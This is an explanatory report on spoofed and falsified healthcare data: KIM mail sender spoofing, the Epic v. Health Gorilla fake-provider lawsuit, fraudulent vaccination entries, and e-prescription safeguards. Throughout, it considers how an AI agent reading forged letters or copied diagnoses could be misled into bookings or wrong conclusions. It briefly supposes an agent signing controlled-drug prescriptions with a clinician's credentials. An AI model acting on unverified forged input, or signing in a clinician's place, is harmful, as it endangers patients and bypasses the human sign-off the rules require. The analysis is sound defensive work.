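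After years of finding faults in KIM, he still said he would rather send sensitive data through it than by fax or ordinary email. He called its architecture structurally flawed in many places, partly because it has to work with more than 130 different practice management systems, but he thought its overall security was fairly high.

### What changed in 2026

The November fixes did not solve everything. Gematik was also planning to add another signature to the mail headers, which include the sender's address, and had put a draft of the new specification out for consultation. This could make it harder to attach a false address to a genuine message, but it would not help much if the address itself used a misleading name. For those cases, gematik said it would add checks on deceptive account names, according to Particle.news' *Germany’s KIM Health Messaging Found Vulnerable to Sender Spoofing*.

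The larger fix is KIM version 1.5.5, which was in development in February 2026, according to gematik's *Roadmap der TI-Produkte 2026 Q1* (2026), and still in development when gematik (2026) updated its plans on 27 May. The agency says the release will close security gaps and correct design weaknesses reported in September 2025, presumably by Saatjohann. The roadmap does not mention the header signature by name. Version 1.6, which will connect KIM to a newer directory, was still being designed.

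Eight months had passed between the reports and the May roadmap, and the new version still needed product approval and a rollout. Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because a rushed update that stopped laboratory results from arriving could do more immediate harm than the flaw it fixed. The *Konzept für die kontrollierte Inbetriebnahme KIM (KOM-LE)* (gematik, 2026) requires a supplier to test each update in the live system with all other approved KIM products, and to reverse it if security or normal operation is in doubt.

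The standard tests at that stage cover a small message, a large message and an error that should produce a failure notice, but not a false sender. Gematik can add further tests. The approval process that comes first is a more natural place to look for security faults, but Saatjohann and colleagues had reason to doubt that process too. The module they examined in 2022 had passed it despite storing the full text of patients' messages in its log files, which Gematik's rules prohibited and its approval tests were supposed to detect.

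Practices also have to install the fixes. In the earlier analysis, the T-Systems module did not update itself or notify practices of new versions. Someone had to log in to a website and compare version numbers. If some practices still have to check this way, a false message that an updated module rejects could get through at a practice with an older version.

### The letter after the signature check

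KIM protects a message only as far as the client module, which removes the encryption and signature and passes an ordinary readable letter to the practice's software. According to heise online's *BSI studies reveal patchy IT security in healthcare*, the BSI found that several practice management systems then sent patient data unencrypted across the practice's own network. Manufacturers argued that this network was trustworthy. Earlier BSI investigations had found unsecured Wi-Fi, open network sockets in treatment rooms and infected computers, so the argument is about as weak as it was for American hospitals sending HL7 messages.

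An agent would probably read the letter after the practice's software has filed it. By then, the agent may be able to tell only that the letter came through KIM. Suppose a practice has told it to book urgent appointments for any patient referred by the local cardiologist. A letter that falsely bears the cardiologist's name would then be enough to trigger a booking. A practice that wants such a rule needs software that stores the key holder's identity with the letter and compares it with the cardiologist's directory entry.

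The doctor's personal signature on the letter would be better evidence of who wrote it than the signature on the message. Saatjohann's findings concerned the message signature, and heise online does not report that he forged a doctor's personal signature. An agent could therefore check the personal signature before acting and send any letter without one to staff. This would be less convenient, since some useful documents have no personal signature.

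Gematik's plans make it more important to check who is behind a name. Its May roadmap includes bots with their own profiles for TI-Messenger, a chat service for healthcare, and an electronic referral that is still at an exploratory stage. A profile could help staff recognise a bot as software, but somebody would still have to check that the bot belongs to the practice whose name it uses. No check of this kind was made when Saatjohann registered his false address.

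### Fax and scanned letters

A fax has no such check to repair. Anyone with a telephone line can send one, and neither the letterhead nor the number at the top proves who sent it. A scanned letter may not even include a number. The doctor's signature is only an image, which software cannot verify with a cryptographic key. Neither format lets the receiver detect whether someone altered the page before sending it.

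KIM is clearly better than fax, even with the faults Saatjohann found. Its encryption keeps most outsiders from reading the letter, its signature reveals later changes, and gematik can add a missing identity check through an update. These benefits last only while the letter stays digital. If a practice prints a KIM letter and faxes it to a specialist, the specialist receives an unverified image.

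Staff can verify a fax by phoning the practice that supposedly sent it, as long as they take the number from a directory and not from the letterhead. This works well for one surprising letter, but a clinic that receives hundreds of referrals a week will not do it for all of them, and companies sell referral agents partly to reduce the time staff spend on the phone.

An agent could do some of the checking itself by comparing the fax number with a list of known practices and checking whether the referring doctor is in the patient's record. A mismatch would be a good reason to ask a person to look, but a match would be weaker evidence, because a sender can set the fax number and may know the name of the patient's doctor. The clinic would still need to call back before letting the agent do anything that depends on who wrote the letter.

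## Alleged fake providers on US record networks: Epic v. Health Gorilla

Computers on the large American record networks request and send patient records automatically, which leaves no time to telephone the supposed sender, as a clinic can when it doubts a fax. The networks rely mainly on a check made when an organisation joins. In January 2026 Epic and four other healthcare organisations alleged that several companies had passed this check by posing as providers of care, and had then taken nearly 300,000 patient records. The lawsuit also concerns inbound clinical data, because the plaintiffs alleged that the companies sent worthless documents back, although news reports mostly treated it as a privacy case.

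### How a request gets its answer

When a patient arrives at an unfamiliar hospital, its EHR can request the patient's history from other providers. Two national frameworks set the rules for these requests: Carequality and the newer, government-backed TEFCA (Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement). Carequality says more than 600,000 care providers, 50,000 clinics and 4,200 hospitals use its service to exchange 1.2 billion documents a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*.

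A clinic joins through an intermediary, which vouches for it and is supposed to confirm that it treats patients. The clinic then appears in a directory, and other participants must release records that it requests for treatment (Keeler, *Epic v. Health Gorilla*). Health Gorilla is an intermediary on both frameworks. It also competes with Epic, which runs its own TEFCA network (Health Data Management, *Charges fly as Epic files legal complaint against Health Gorilla*).

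According to The HIPAA Journal's *Epic Sues Health Information Exchange Network Alleging Improper Record Access*, an authorised participant can view a person's records by giving basic details such as a name and address. The participant also states the purpose of the request. Treatment is the most useful purpose to state, because American privacy law lets providers share records for treatment without the patient's signature.

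If a hospital in Ohio receives a request from a clinic in Texas, its software can check that the clinic is a listed participant and that the request is marked as treatment. It normally can't check whether the clinic employs a doctor or has ever seen the patient. The hospital relies on the directory, which depends on the intermediary, which relies partly on what the clinic said about itself when it joined. A mistake by the intermediary therefore affects every hospital on the network.

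This design is reasonable because an emergency doctor can't wait while two hospitals' lawyers exchange letters, and no hospital could investigate thousands of clinics by itself. Refusing a request is also risky. Software developers can lose their federal certification if regulators find they have blocked information, according to Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*. Trinity Health, one of the plaintiffs, told patients in a notice that its exchanges are automated and that federal regulations require doctors and hospitals treating the same patient to share information.

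Carequality told Fierce Healthcare that intermediaries are responsible for overseeing their clients and ensuring that they comply, so the check is meant to continue after a client joins. But an intermediary has limited means of seeing whether treatment takes place, and it makes money by connecting clients.

### What the complaint alleges

Epic filed the complaint on 13 January 2026 in a federal court in California. The other plaintiffs were Trinity Health, Reid Health, UMass Memorial Health and OCHIN, a non-profit that supplies technology to community health centres. They sued Health Gorilla and more than a dozen companies and individuals for fraud, aiding fraud, breach of contract, unfair competition and computer misuse, according to The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*.

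The plaintiffs allege that some of these companies requested records under the pretense of treating patients, then marketed the records to lawyers seeking people to join mass lawsuits. Epic's *What You Put Up With Is What You Stand For* quotes the complaint on how they allegedly posed as providers, using "fictitious websites, shell entities, and sham National Provider Identification (NPI) numbers". An NPI number identifies a provider in a national register, and other systems use it to distinguish doctors with the same name, but it does not show that its holder is treating a particular patient.

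The most detailed allegations concern RavillaMed, which offers to manage chronic illness. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports that RavillaMed allegedly obtained more than 17,000 patient records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October. Its website had stock photographs and little about how it delivered care, and lacked important contact details. RavillaMed also sent back far fewer records than it took, which Epic calls atypical of a healthcare provider.

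None of this proves that RavillaMed treated no patients. Many real clinics have poor websites, and a new company that manages patients remotely might collect long histories before it has written much itself. The imbalance is still a useful warning because an intermediary or an EHR supplier can measure it without reading anyone's notes, but it only becomes visible after a company has taken a large number of records.

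According to the complaint, companies that lost access came back under other names. Carequality banned the company Integritort in October 2024. The plaintiffs allege that its former chief executive then co-founded Mammoth, which began requesting records through Health Gorilla. If so, the ban had little effect, because it applied to a company and the people behind it could start another. An intermediary that checked only Mammoth's documents could have missed its link to Integritort.

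### The "junk data"

The complaint accuses the defendants of hiding their activity by "inserting junk data into patient medical records", in the words of Epic's announcement. The HIPAA Journal reports that the documents RavillaMed shared allegedly contained no evidence that a clinician had treated anyone. Some included earlier diagnoses of kinds that often feature in litigation. Others had no clinical value, and Epic calls them "clinical camouflage". Mammoth allegedly returned worthless documents as well.

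A real clinic that obtains a patient's history on these networks is expected to make its own notes available in return, so that the next doctor can see them. A company that only took records would stand out. The alleged junk needed no break-in or stolen password, because it would have travelled by the same route as an honest clinic's notes, from a participant listed in the directory.

It is less clear whether the documents reached patients' charts. Epic's announcement describes junk inside patients' medical records, whereas The HIPAA Journal and TechTarget's *Epic, health systems file lawsuit alleging HIE exploitation* describe useless documents that the companies put into the exchange frameworks. An EHR often keeps documents from other organisations separate from the hospital's own notes and labels them with their source. A clinician may copy a diagnosis from one of them into the hospital's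 problem list for the patient, but documents that nobody copied from would have stayed outside the chart.

That separation gives doctors modest protection. A doctor looking for last month's heart scan will probably skip a vague document from an unknown company, or close it after a few seconds. Software that summarises everything available won't skip such documents unless its designers make it do so. If a summary includes an outside document, as Epic's can, it makes little difference to the reader which part of the EHR the document came from.

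The repeated diagnoses are the harder problem, because some of them may be true. Suppose a patient was correctly diagnosed with kidney disease in 2019, and a company copies that diagnosis into a new document. An agent that compared the document with the patient's history would find that they agree, because the diagnosis came from that history. But the document falsely suggests that another provider has recently seen the patient and reached the same conclusion. An agent might count the copy as independent evidence of the disease, or decide that someone is already managing the illness and the patient needs no appointment.

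No injury from the alleged conduct is publicly known. Epic's announcement describes a risk to patient safety and wasted clinician time, but names no patient whose treatment changed. According to Health Data Management, the plaintiffs say they had to spend money and staff time on investigations and on "data integrity and privacy issues". This is plausible even if nobody acted on the documents, because a hospital that learns a source is suspect has to find out what that source sent.

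Intent will also be difficult to prove. Real clinics produce many nearly empty documents, and templates routinely carry old diagnoses forward. To show that these documents were meant to deceive, the plaintiffs would need evidence of why the companies wrote them, such as internal messages, or proof that the visits never happened.

### Health Gorilla's answer

Health Gorilla denies the allegations. In a statement of 27 January, Health Gorilla (2026) said it had suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and had begun investigating how the clients used the data. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, compared Epic's conduct to shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. When the suit was filed, RavillaMed and the other clients named in it also denied Epic's claims.

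In February, Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the lawsuit was a governance dispute and that the networks' contracts already had a process for handling it (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*). It also argued that the lawsuit relies on facts the company had volunteered during months of investigation, and that it lacked actual knowledge of wrongdoing. An Epic spokesperson replied that lack of knowledge was no excuse, because Health Gorilla had a duty to know why its clients were taking records (Wicklund, 2026, *Health Gorilla Asks Court to Dismiss Epic Lawsuit*).

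The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Health Gorilla may well not have known what its clients did with the records. But for a hospital that relies on the directory, the result is the same whether an intermediary was deceived or chose to ignore the misuse. That difference matters a great deal in deciding who should pay, but it hardly affects whether an agent should trust a document because a listed participant sent it.

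More broadly, Health Gorilla calls the lawsuit "an attack on interoperability", meaning the ability of different record systems to exchange data. It accuses Epic of using its size to keep competitors away from clinical data. Epic does have a commercial interest, and stricter checks on who can join the networks would probably benefit the largest company already on them. Particle Health, another company that connects clients to records, is suing Epic under antitrust law, and a judge let part of that case proceed in September 2025. The attorney general of Texas has also sued Epic. None of this shows whether RavillaMed treated patients, and Epic could be right about the fake clinics and still benefit from the remedy.

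LlamaLab, a defendant that retrieves records for injured people, filed its own motion. It said it had no connection with the other defendants and had never sold or misused patient data. On 26 March, the plaintiffs asked the judge to reject the motions, according to MLex's *Health Gorilla, others must face US claims over access to health data* (2026).

### GuardDog's admission and SelfRx's denial

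In a judgment agreed with the plaintiffs and filed on 13 March, one defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted some of the allegations. It said that it had planned to provide chronic care and remote monitoring, but that this "did not happen". Instead, it had requested, reviewed and summarised medical records and given them to law firms. It obtained the records "by asserting a treatment purpose", as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026).

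The judgment permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through either framework and orders it to delete what it had obtained. The judgment does not affect the claims against the other defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026). GuardDog did not admit to inserting junk data.

GuardDog's account of Health Gorilla's role is much less useful. In the judgment, GuardDog said it had understood that Health Gorilla knew about GuardDog's work for law firms. Days later, TechTarget reports, the two companies issued a joint press release in which a GuardDog co-owner said that GuardDog had always told Health Gorilla its services were for treatment, "and they were". That statement is hard to reconcile with the judgment. GuardDog also had reasons to settle, because the plaintiffs asked for no damages and released it from their claims.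 GuardDog's admission about its own business went against its interests, so the admission deserves more weight than anything GuardDog has said about others.

The filing also describes requests made in another company's name. IPCSG's *Medical Records Sold to Lawyers Without Patients Knowledge or Consent* (2026), a patient group's newsletter, summarises the claim. GuardDog's predecessor, Critical Care Nurse Consulting, had accessed Carequality through another defendant, Unit 387. According to GuardDog, Unit 387 then requested records in the predecessor's name without permission, and GuardDog did not learn the full extent of this until 2025. If this allegation by one defendant against another is accurate, hospitals were answering requests that came neither from a care provider nor from the company named on them.

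Something similar may have happened to SelfRx, on a larger scale. The plaintiffs accused the company, which also trades as Myself.Health, of taking more than 100,000 records. They dropped their claims against it in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). According to Epic's *Abuse on the Interoperability Networks* (2026), someone took the records using SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. SelfRx's founder swore that the company had requested records for only 21 patients, and said, "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records."

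The founder's sworn statement is not a finding, the founder had an obvious interest in making it, and the dropping of the claims doesn't establish that it is true. But nobody has publicly shown who made the requests, even though each went out under a listed name and many organisations will have kept logs. The German mail system had a comparable gap when its software accepted a valid key without checking whose it was. A directory entry identifies an account, but a hospital still has to trust that the account's owner controls it.

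The court had scheduled a 23 April hearing on Health Gorilla's motion. The Sequoia Project lists the case as pending and reports that the injunction against GuardDog was granted and the claims against SelfRx were withdrawn. No court has decided whether Health Gorilla, RavillaMed or Mammoth did what the plaintiffs allege, or whether anyone inserted junk data on purpose.

### What an access token can limit

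Keeler thinks that if the allegations are true, lawsuits alone will not fix the problem and the networks will need significant technical changes. FHIR provides some of what those changes would require. Unlike HL7 v2, it defines structures for recording who wrote an entry and attaching a signature to it. It also works with a widely used method for controlling what each application may do.

That method is called SMART on FHIR. An application registers with the provider's system and requests an access token. The token's scopes define which kinds of data the application may use and whether it may read, search, create, change or delete them. A hospital could let an agent read referral requests and laboratory results and create appointments, but give it no scope for prescriptions. If a misleading letter then led the agent to try to prescribe something, the server would reject the request.

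Access scopes are a valuable protection because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. But a scope that lets an agent create appointments allows foolish ones as well as sensible ones, and it doesn't verify that the letter that prompted the booking was genuine. A token also doesn't show that the right person is using an account.

The base FHIR standard strongly recommends access control but leaves the method to whoever builds the system. American certification rules require a certified EHR to offer a FHIR interface that supports SMART, so most large American hospitals can issue scoped tokens. The requirement covers reading records, and suppliers have much more freedom to decide whether and how outside software can write to records. An agent that books or orders therefore depends on what the supplier has built and what the hospital has switched on.

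Tokens would not have stopped a fake clinic that passed its initial check, because it would have registered, received a valid token and used it within its scopes. The weakness is in deciding who should get a token, which FHIR leaves to people.

Patients who ask for their own records face a stricter identity check than companies that request records as treating providers. CMS's *Health Gorilla*, a page from the US agency that runs Medicare, describes how the company handles patients' requests. Health Gorilla confirms that an approved service, currently CLEAR or ID.me, has verified the person to a set government standard, and it checks the requester and the purpose before releasing anything. A company that asks for thousands of people's records as a treating provider goes through a check when it joins, and after that it mostly just states its purpose. The difference is understandable because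 clinicians need records quickly, often for patients who cannot respond, but it means the stricter check applies to the requester who can obtain the least data.

Don Rucker, a former national coordinator for health IT, proposes releasing data only under a signed business agreement and with permission from the patient, the payer or the provider. He told Fierce Healthcare that direct, auditable control through modern interfaces becomes more necessary as data exchange grows. His proposal would make mass collection by a fake clinic much harder. It could also slow an emergency department that needs an unconscious patient's history. The networks would therefore need an exception, and someone would have to police its use.

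### Who wrote the entry

FHIR stores the provenance of an entry, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result, in a separate *Provenance* record that points to the entry. This record can include a *Signature*, which holds the cryptographic signature, the signer, the time and the reason for signing. For example, a doctor might sign a letter as its author, and a colleague might sign it to confirm having checked it.

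The base standard makes both optional, so a server can hold thousands of diagnoses without Provenance for any of them. The American rules again go further. Certified systems must be able to supply the organisation that authored the data and when it did so, but the rules do not require a signature on each entry. As a result, basic authorship details are widely available in American EHRs, at least through the certified interface, while signed entries appear to be rare. An agent can often find out which organisation is listed as a note's author, but it usually has no cryptographic proof that the listing is correct.

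In the alleged scheme, this information might have been correct. A useless document from RavillaMed could have named RavillaMed as its author and carried the right date, and a signature would have confirmed both. Neither the information nor the signature would have shown that no clinician had seen the patient.

Provenance could also prompt an agent to ask a person about a document from an organisation the patient has never visited. If a copied diagnosis kept a link to its source, the agent could avoid counting it as a second opinion. Provenance would help most after somebody discovers a problem. If a court bars a company from the networks, a hospital with complete provenance records can search for everything the company sent and review it. Without those records, staff have to look through charts by hand.

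These benefits depend on keeping provenance information at each step. When a clinician accepts an outside diagnosis into the hospital's own list, the EHR may show the clinician as its author, and the link to the original document can become hard to find. A summary that condenses ten documents into one paragraph can also lose the sources. A hospital that wants its agents to use provenance would have to give it to them with the text and keep it attached to whatever they write.

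### What HTI-5 would change

In late December 2025 the US health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of the criteria EHR products must meet for federal certification. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* (2026) links several recent proposals on health data to a January 2025 executive order on deregulation, and says the proposals are meant to speed up the adoption of AI.

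HTI-5 would remove criteria on integrity and authentication, among others. The integrity criterion tests whether a product can detect that someone has altered health information during an exchange. The authentication criterion tests whether it can verify users and limit what they can access. The department regards many of the criteria as redundant, and it may be right about large suppliers, because no hospital would buy an EHR without user accounts. HIPAA's Security Rule would also still apply.

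Certification requires the supplier to prove that a product has a function, while HIPAA makes the hospital responsible for protecting its data. If the certification criteria were removed, a small practice would have to ask each supplier about functions it can now assume are present.

HTI-5 would also make access easier for AI agents. American rules already forbid suppliers and providers from unreasonably blocking access to electronic health information. The proposal would make clear that access and use include automated means, such as AI systems that act without a person. A hospital or supplier could find it harder to refuse a request just because an agent made it. That would help a patient whose agent collects test results from five clinics. It would also increase the number of automated requesters whose identity and purpose need verifying, while the government stopped testing some of the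 functions that help with this.

The department took comments on HTI-5 until the end of February 2026. The proposal has no legal force, and the existing criteria apply until a final rule replaces them. Even after that, hospitals could still write the existing criteria into their supplier contracts, including a requirement that software keep the author and source of every outside document an agent reads.

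## False entries and prescriptions made through genuine accounts

The allegations of junk data on the American record networks are still unproven, but courts in several countries have punished people for false entries in official vaccination registers. Doctors and nurses made many of those entries with their own logins.

The COVID-19 pandemic created a market for such entries. In 2021 many European governments required a digital certificate, known as the green pass in Italy and the *passe sanitaire* in France, to enter a restaurant or, for some people, to go to work. A health worker recorded an injection in the register, and that entry entitled the person to a certificate. Someone who bought a false entry got a working certificate and a medical history that included a vaccination they had never received.

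### Vaccinations that never took place

Julie DeVuono, a nurse practitioner who owned a children's clinic on Long Island, New York, sold false COVID-19 vaccination cards and entered the vaccinations in the state's register. Adults paid $220 in 2021 and $350 in 2022, and children's entries cost $85, according to the Suffolk County District Attorney's Office's *Amityville Pediatric Nurse Practitioner Indicted for Selling Forged COVID-19 Vaccination Cards*. Prosecutors said that DeVuono and an employee had recorded a vaccination for an undercover detective who never received one. Police then searched her home and found about $900,000 in cash and a ledger showing more than $1.5 million in profit over roughly three months, according to the office's *Amityville Pediatric Office Owner and an Employee Arrested*. At $350 or less per entry, that profit would mean more than 4,000 false entries.

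DeVuono pleaded guilty in September 2023. In June 2024 a judge gave her five years' probation and six months in jail, with the option of 840 hours of community service instead. She also gave up her nursing licences and more than $1.25 million, according to *Amityville Nurse Sentenced for Forging COVID-19 Vaccine Cards, Laundering $1.2M*.

The state also suspected her of falsifying records of routine childhood vaccines, such as those for measles and polio. By September 2024 the health department said it had identified more than 1,500 false records, Newsday reported. Her lawyer in the criminal case said she had told him she never falsified childhood records, and that no parent had come forward to say otherwise. Kovac (2026), in *Former Suffolk nurse who falsified COVID-19 vaccine cards*, reports that in July 2026 the department found false records for 162 children and ordered her to pay $544,000,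 its largest penalty ever for vaccination fraud. The figure of 1,500 probably counts individual doses, since each child needs many.

Two other New York cases involved children's vaccination records rather than COVID-19 certificates. Fortune (2024) reported that the state fined Jeanette Breen, a midwife, $300,000 for giving nearly 1,500 children homeopathic pellets and recording them as vaccinated. In *116 kids left vulnerable to measles, polio after nurse falsified vaccine records*, Kekatos (2024) reported that the state also imposed a $55,000 penalty on a nurse practitioner it accused of falsifying the records of 116 children.

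Italian judges imposed longer prison terms. A judge in Pistoia sentenced a doctor to five years and three months for pretending to vaccinate 60 patients, although the prosecutor had asked for four years, according to L'Unione Sarda's *He pretended to vaccinate patients against Covid*. In Rimini, investigators examined 224 doses attributed to one dentist. The dentist agreed to four years and six months, the longest sentence among the 55 plea deals the judge accepted, according to Altarimini's *Maxi processo Green Pass a Rimini, pioggia di patteggiamenti* (2026).

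Police alleged that Mauro Passarini, a GP near Ravenna, collected 15 vials of vaccine, about 90 doses, and that 13 of the vials were useless because he had kept them at room temperature. He allegedly falsely recorded patients as vaccinated in the regional system, and the health ministry issued passes based on those entries, La Cronaca di Ravenna (2021) reported. The ministry had no reason to question an entry from an authorised vaccinator. Investigators looked into 226 people. By May 2024 a court had sentenced 24 of them to terms of eight to twelve months and cleared 17, while 98 faced trial and others sought plea deals, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024).

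French courts mostly gave suspended sentences. A GP on the island of La Réunion received six months, a one-year ban from practice and a €10,000 fine for 97 false passes, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The newspaper also reported that eight firefighters near Paris received between three months and a year for making passes for themselves or colleagues. The longest sentence went to an 18-year-old who had made ten for colleagues as well as his own.

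Some of the doctors did not do it for money. One in the Cantal, in central France, charged nothing and told the court that he had felt sorry for people who couldn't work, though he also considered the vaccine harmful. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that he was banned from practice for five years. It also reports that another doctor, in the Hautes-Alpes, issued several hundred false certificates while giving real COVID-19 vaccinations to other patients. A register that blocked all of this second doctor's entries would also have lost the records of those real vaccinations.

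### Entries made with other people's logins

People can also use a health professional's account to make false entries without the owner's knowledge. In December 2021 a nurse in Angers, France, complained to the police that somebody had used the nurse's professional account to issue huge numbers of vaccination certificates. The nurse had never vaccinated anyone against COVID-19. The following month police arrested 13 people suspected of producing more than 110,000 false passes using health professionals' identities, Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported. If that number is right, this one group made far more false passes than all the doctors and nurses above.

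Another French network advertised on Snapchat and charged €250 to €330 a pass. It collected buyers' names and social security numbers, then broke into the vaccination database to add them. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reports sales of nearly €400,000 between May and November 2021, or roughly 1,200 to 1,600 passes at those prices. An anonymous tip led police to 11 members, and five appeared before a court in Nanterre.

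Police in Spain have described both staff who sold their access and logins that may have been stolen. They arrested a nursing assistant and a nurse at La Paz hospital in Madrid, and accused the assistant of leading a group that made up to 2,200 false entries in the national register, according to Bay Radio's *A nursing assistant at the La Paz Hospital, the 'ringleader'*. A later phase of the inquiry found 600 more customers, whom the group had registered using different login keys, and brought the arrests to 11, MiraCorredor reported. In January 2022 police announced seven arrests in Madrid and Barcelona over a network run from France that had allegedly recruited health workers for their access to the register. Police were still investigating whether it had also stolen keys, according to Digital de León. These figures come from police accounts of arrests and may not all be upheld at trial.

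Prevention depends heavily on whether the account's owner lied, sold the login or lost it, though this makes little difference to the hospital or ministry that receives the entry. A second login factor, such as a code from a separate device, would have made the Angers nurse's account much harder to misuse, but it would not have stopped DeVuono.

### How people noticed

The registers accepted all these entries, and people discovered by other means that they were false. In Pistoia, a mother complained to the police because she worried that her 20-year-old son, who was firmly against vaccines, had no protection. The Ravenna case began in Belluno, where prosecutors ordered a medical test for a girl whom the register listed as vaccinated. She had no antibodies, and almost all of Passarini's other patients who volunteered for testing had none either.

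Health authorities found some cases by looking at who was getting vaccinated. Many of the Rimini dentist's patients came from outside the area, and some were openly anti-vaccine health workers whom the authority had already suspended for refusing the injection. On La Réunion, officials noticed that the GP's patient numbers had risen suddenly.

DeVuono's own figures were at least as odd. According to Newsday, she reported no vaccinations in her first 17 years as a nurse, then more than 7,500 for children in two years. She began reporting them after New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019. A simple program could have flagged that jump, but it would also flag a clinic that had honestly just begun to offer vaccines, so someone would still have to call or visit.

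Smaller frauds are harder to detect because a doctor who falsified two or three entries a month among hundreds of real ones would not produce an unusual total. Emanuela Petrillo, a health worker in north-eastern Italy, was accused of faking injections of hundreds of children between 2009 and 2017, before there was any market in certificates. An appeal court reduced her sentence from eight and a half years to four under an agreement with the prosecution, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University who studies vaccine fraud, told Newsday that nobody knows how common such fraud is because it is so difficult to detect.

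Removing false entries can take much longer than making them. New York needed about two years to find and remove DeVuono's false childhood entries, partly because it had to work out which schools her patients attended. In Ravenna, the health authority started cancelling the false vaccinations and the passes linked to them as soon as it received a seizure order for 79 passes, according to La Cronaca di Ravenna. In Ancona, where police accused a vaccination-centre nurse of faking injections for payment, prosecutors ordered a digital seizure of all the suspects' passes, according to Polizia di Stato's *Ancona* (2022).

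Nobody could rely on the children's records. In October 2023 two county health departments advised schools to reject all routine vaccination records from DeVuono's clinic. Some schools did so, but others refused under pressure from parents' lawyers. One Long Island district barred her patients nearly three years after her arrest, according to ABC News' *Some children tied to NY nurse's fake vaccine scheme are barred*. Families could produce proof from another provider or, for some vaccines, a blood test showing immunity. This must have been infuriating for any family whose child had really been vaccinated.

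An AI agent that books overdue vaccinations from a register would have passed over these children, because the register showed none overdue. According to Audacy, New York permanently barred Breen from its register, deleted her false data and began notifying parents and schools. These steps would not fully solve the problem. If a new paediatrician's EHR had already copied the vaccination history, the agent might go on using the copy, because notifying a parent does not change another clinic's records.

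### Results without an analysis

Laboratory staff have also sent out false results under their own laboratory's name. A court in Nice convicted three medical biologists, the professionals who run French diagnostic laboratories, over nearly 500 negative COVID-19 results issued in 2020 without analysing the samples. They received suspended sentences of 8 to 18 months for endangering others and issuing inaccurate certificates, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The court cleared them of defrauding a public body.

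Unlike in the 2018 demonstration, these results were false before they left the laboratory, so encryption and a signature would not have stopped them. A doctor who telephoned the laboratory to check might have heard the same false result from the people who had made it up. An independent check would have required a new sample, analysed elsewhere.

### Signing for controlled drugs

American law requires much more proof for an electronic prescription of a controlled drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, than for a vaccination entry or a blood result. Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Drug Enforcement Administration introduced in 2010, requires the individual prescriber to sign each prescription and specifies how.

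Before prescribers can sign anything, they must pass identity proofing, in which an approved outside organisation verifies their identity, though a hospital may do this for its own clinicians. The practice or hospital must then confirm that the person is entitled to prescribe controlled drugs and switch on their permission to sign. This takes two people, so one dishonest administrator can't create a prescriber alone.

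Before the prescriber signs, the software must display the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions. The prescriber then signs with two of three factors, which are something they know, such as a password, a physical device kept separate from the computer, and a biometric, such as a fingerprint. Completing this two-factor check counts as a legal signature, and the software stores a digitally signed copy of the prescription. The pharmacy's system, or the last company to handle the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, also signs and stores what arrives, so investigators can compare the two copies if they suspect someone changed the prescription on the way.

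A nurse or secretary may prepare the prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it, and prescribers may not lend their password or device to anybody. The same division of work suits an AI agent, which could fill in an oxycodone prescription after reading a discharge letter, but a clinician would have to sign it. If the clinician left the device plugged in and gave the agent the password, the prescription would carry a valid signature that no clinician had made, which the rule is meant to prevent.

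The rule is a strong defence against a stolen password or an unlocked computer, and it makes it hard to change a signed prescription without leaving evidence. It is weaker if the identity check fails. Someone who persuaded the checking organisation that they were a particular real doctor could receive a valid credential in that doctor's name, much as Saatjohann obtained a working German mail address under a false name. The doctor might learn of it only from a pharmacist's call or an unfamiliar entry in a prescription database.

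The rule can do very little about a prescriber who lies. Starting in February 2019, DeVuono was also sending local pharmacies false electronic prescriptions for oxycodone for people who were not her patients, some of them relatives. One of the charges she admitted concerned 180 tablets she had obtained for herself in her brother's name, according to Newsday. She was a licensed nurse practitioner, so an identity check would have correctly confirmed her identity.

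Pharmacists are the next safeguard, since American law also makes them responsible for refusing a controlled-drug prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose. But a pharmacist would have had trouble telling from a single prescription that the brother was not the prescriber's patient. The prosecutor's office found these prescriptions only in a later investigation.

The fraud also left false information about other people. Pharmacies send their records of controlled drugs to a New York State database that doctors consult before prescribing. Software that read the brother's entry would find a filled opioid prescription from a licensed prescriber. If he later needed pain relief after an operation, the software might warn his surgeon that he was used to opioids, and a dose chosen on that basis could be too high.

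### Records changed after the event

People with valid access can also rewrite a record to hide what they have done. The best-known example is Harold Shipman, the British GP convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Shipman added backdated notes to patients' computer records to make their deaths look natural, including a false history of heart trouble for a woman he had just killed. The practice's software had recorded when he actually typed each note, and prosecutors used those times against him at trial.

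Most people who alter notes are hiding something far less serious than Shipman's murders, but comparing the date on a note with the time it was typed works just as well for a nurse who changes the recorded time of a missed dose. A reader who sees both may notice that ten months of symptoms were entered in a single afternoon, which the date on the note alone would give no reason to suspect. An agent would also need both times to notice this, and a summary of the notes would probably include only the date on the note.

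### Outsiders and changed treatment

None of these cases involves an outsider who changed a real patient's treatment by altering their result or letter. The French network that broke into the vaccination database comes closest, because its members seem to have had no right to access it. But the people whose records it changed had paid for the change and knew it was false, whereas neither a patient with an altered potassium result nor their doctor would know about the alteration.

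These cases also came to light for reasons that might not apply to such an attack. Vaccination fraud on this scale needed hundreds of customers, any of whom could talk, and it left cash, advertisements and unusual totals as evidence. Someone who changed one result for one patient would leave none of these. If a repeat test came back normal, the doctor would most likely blame a damaged sample, which is nearly always the right explanation. If the patient died, the false value might still be recorded as the reason for the treatment. The number of public cases is therefore a poor guide to how many there have been.

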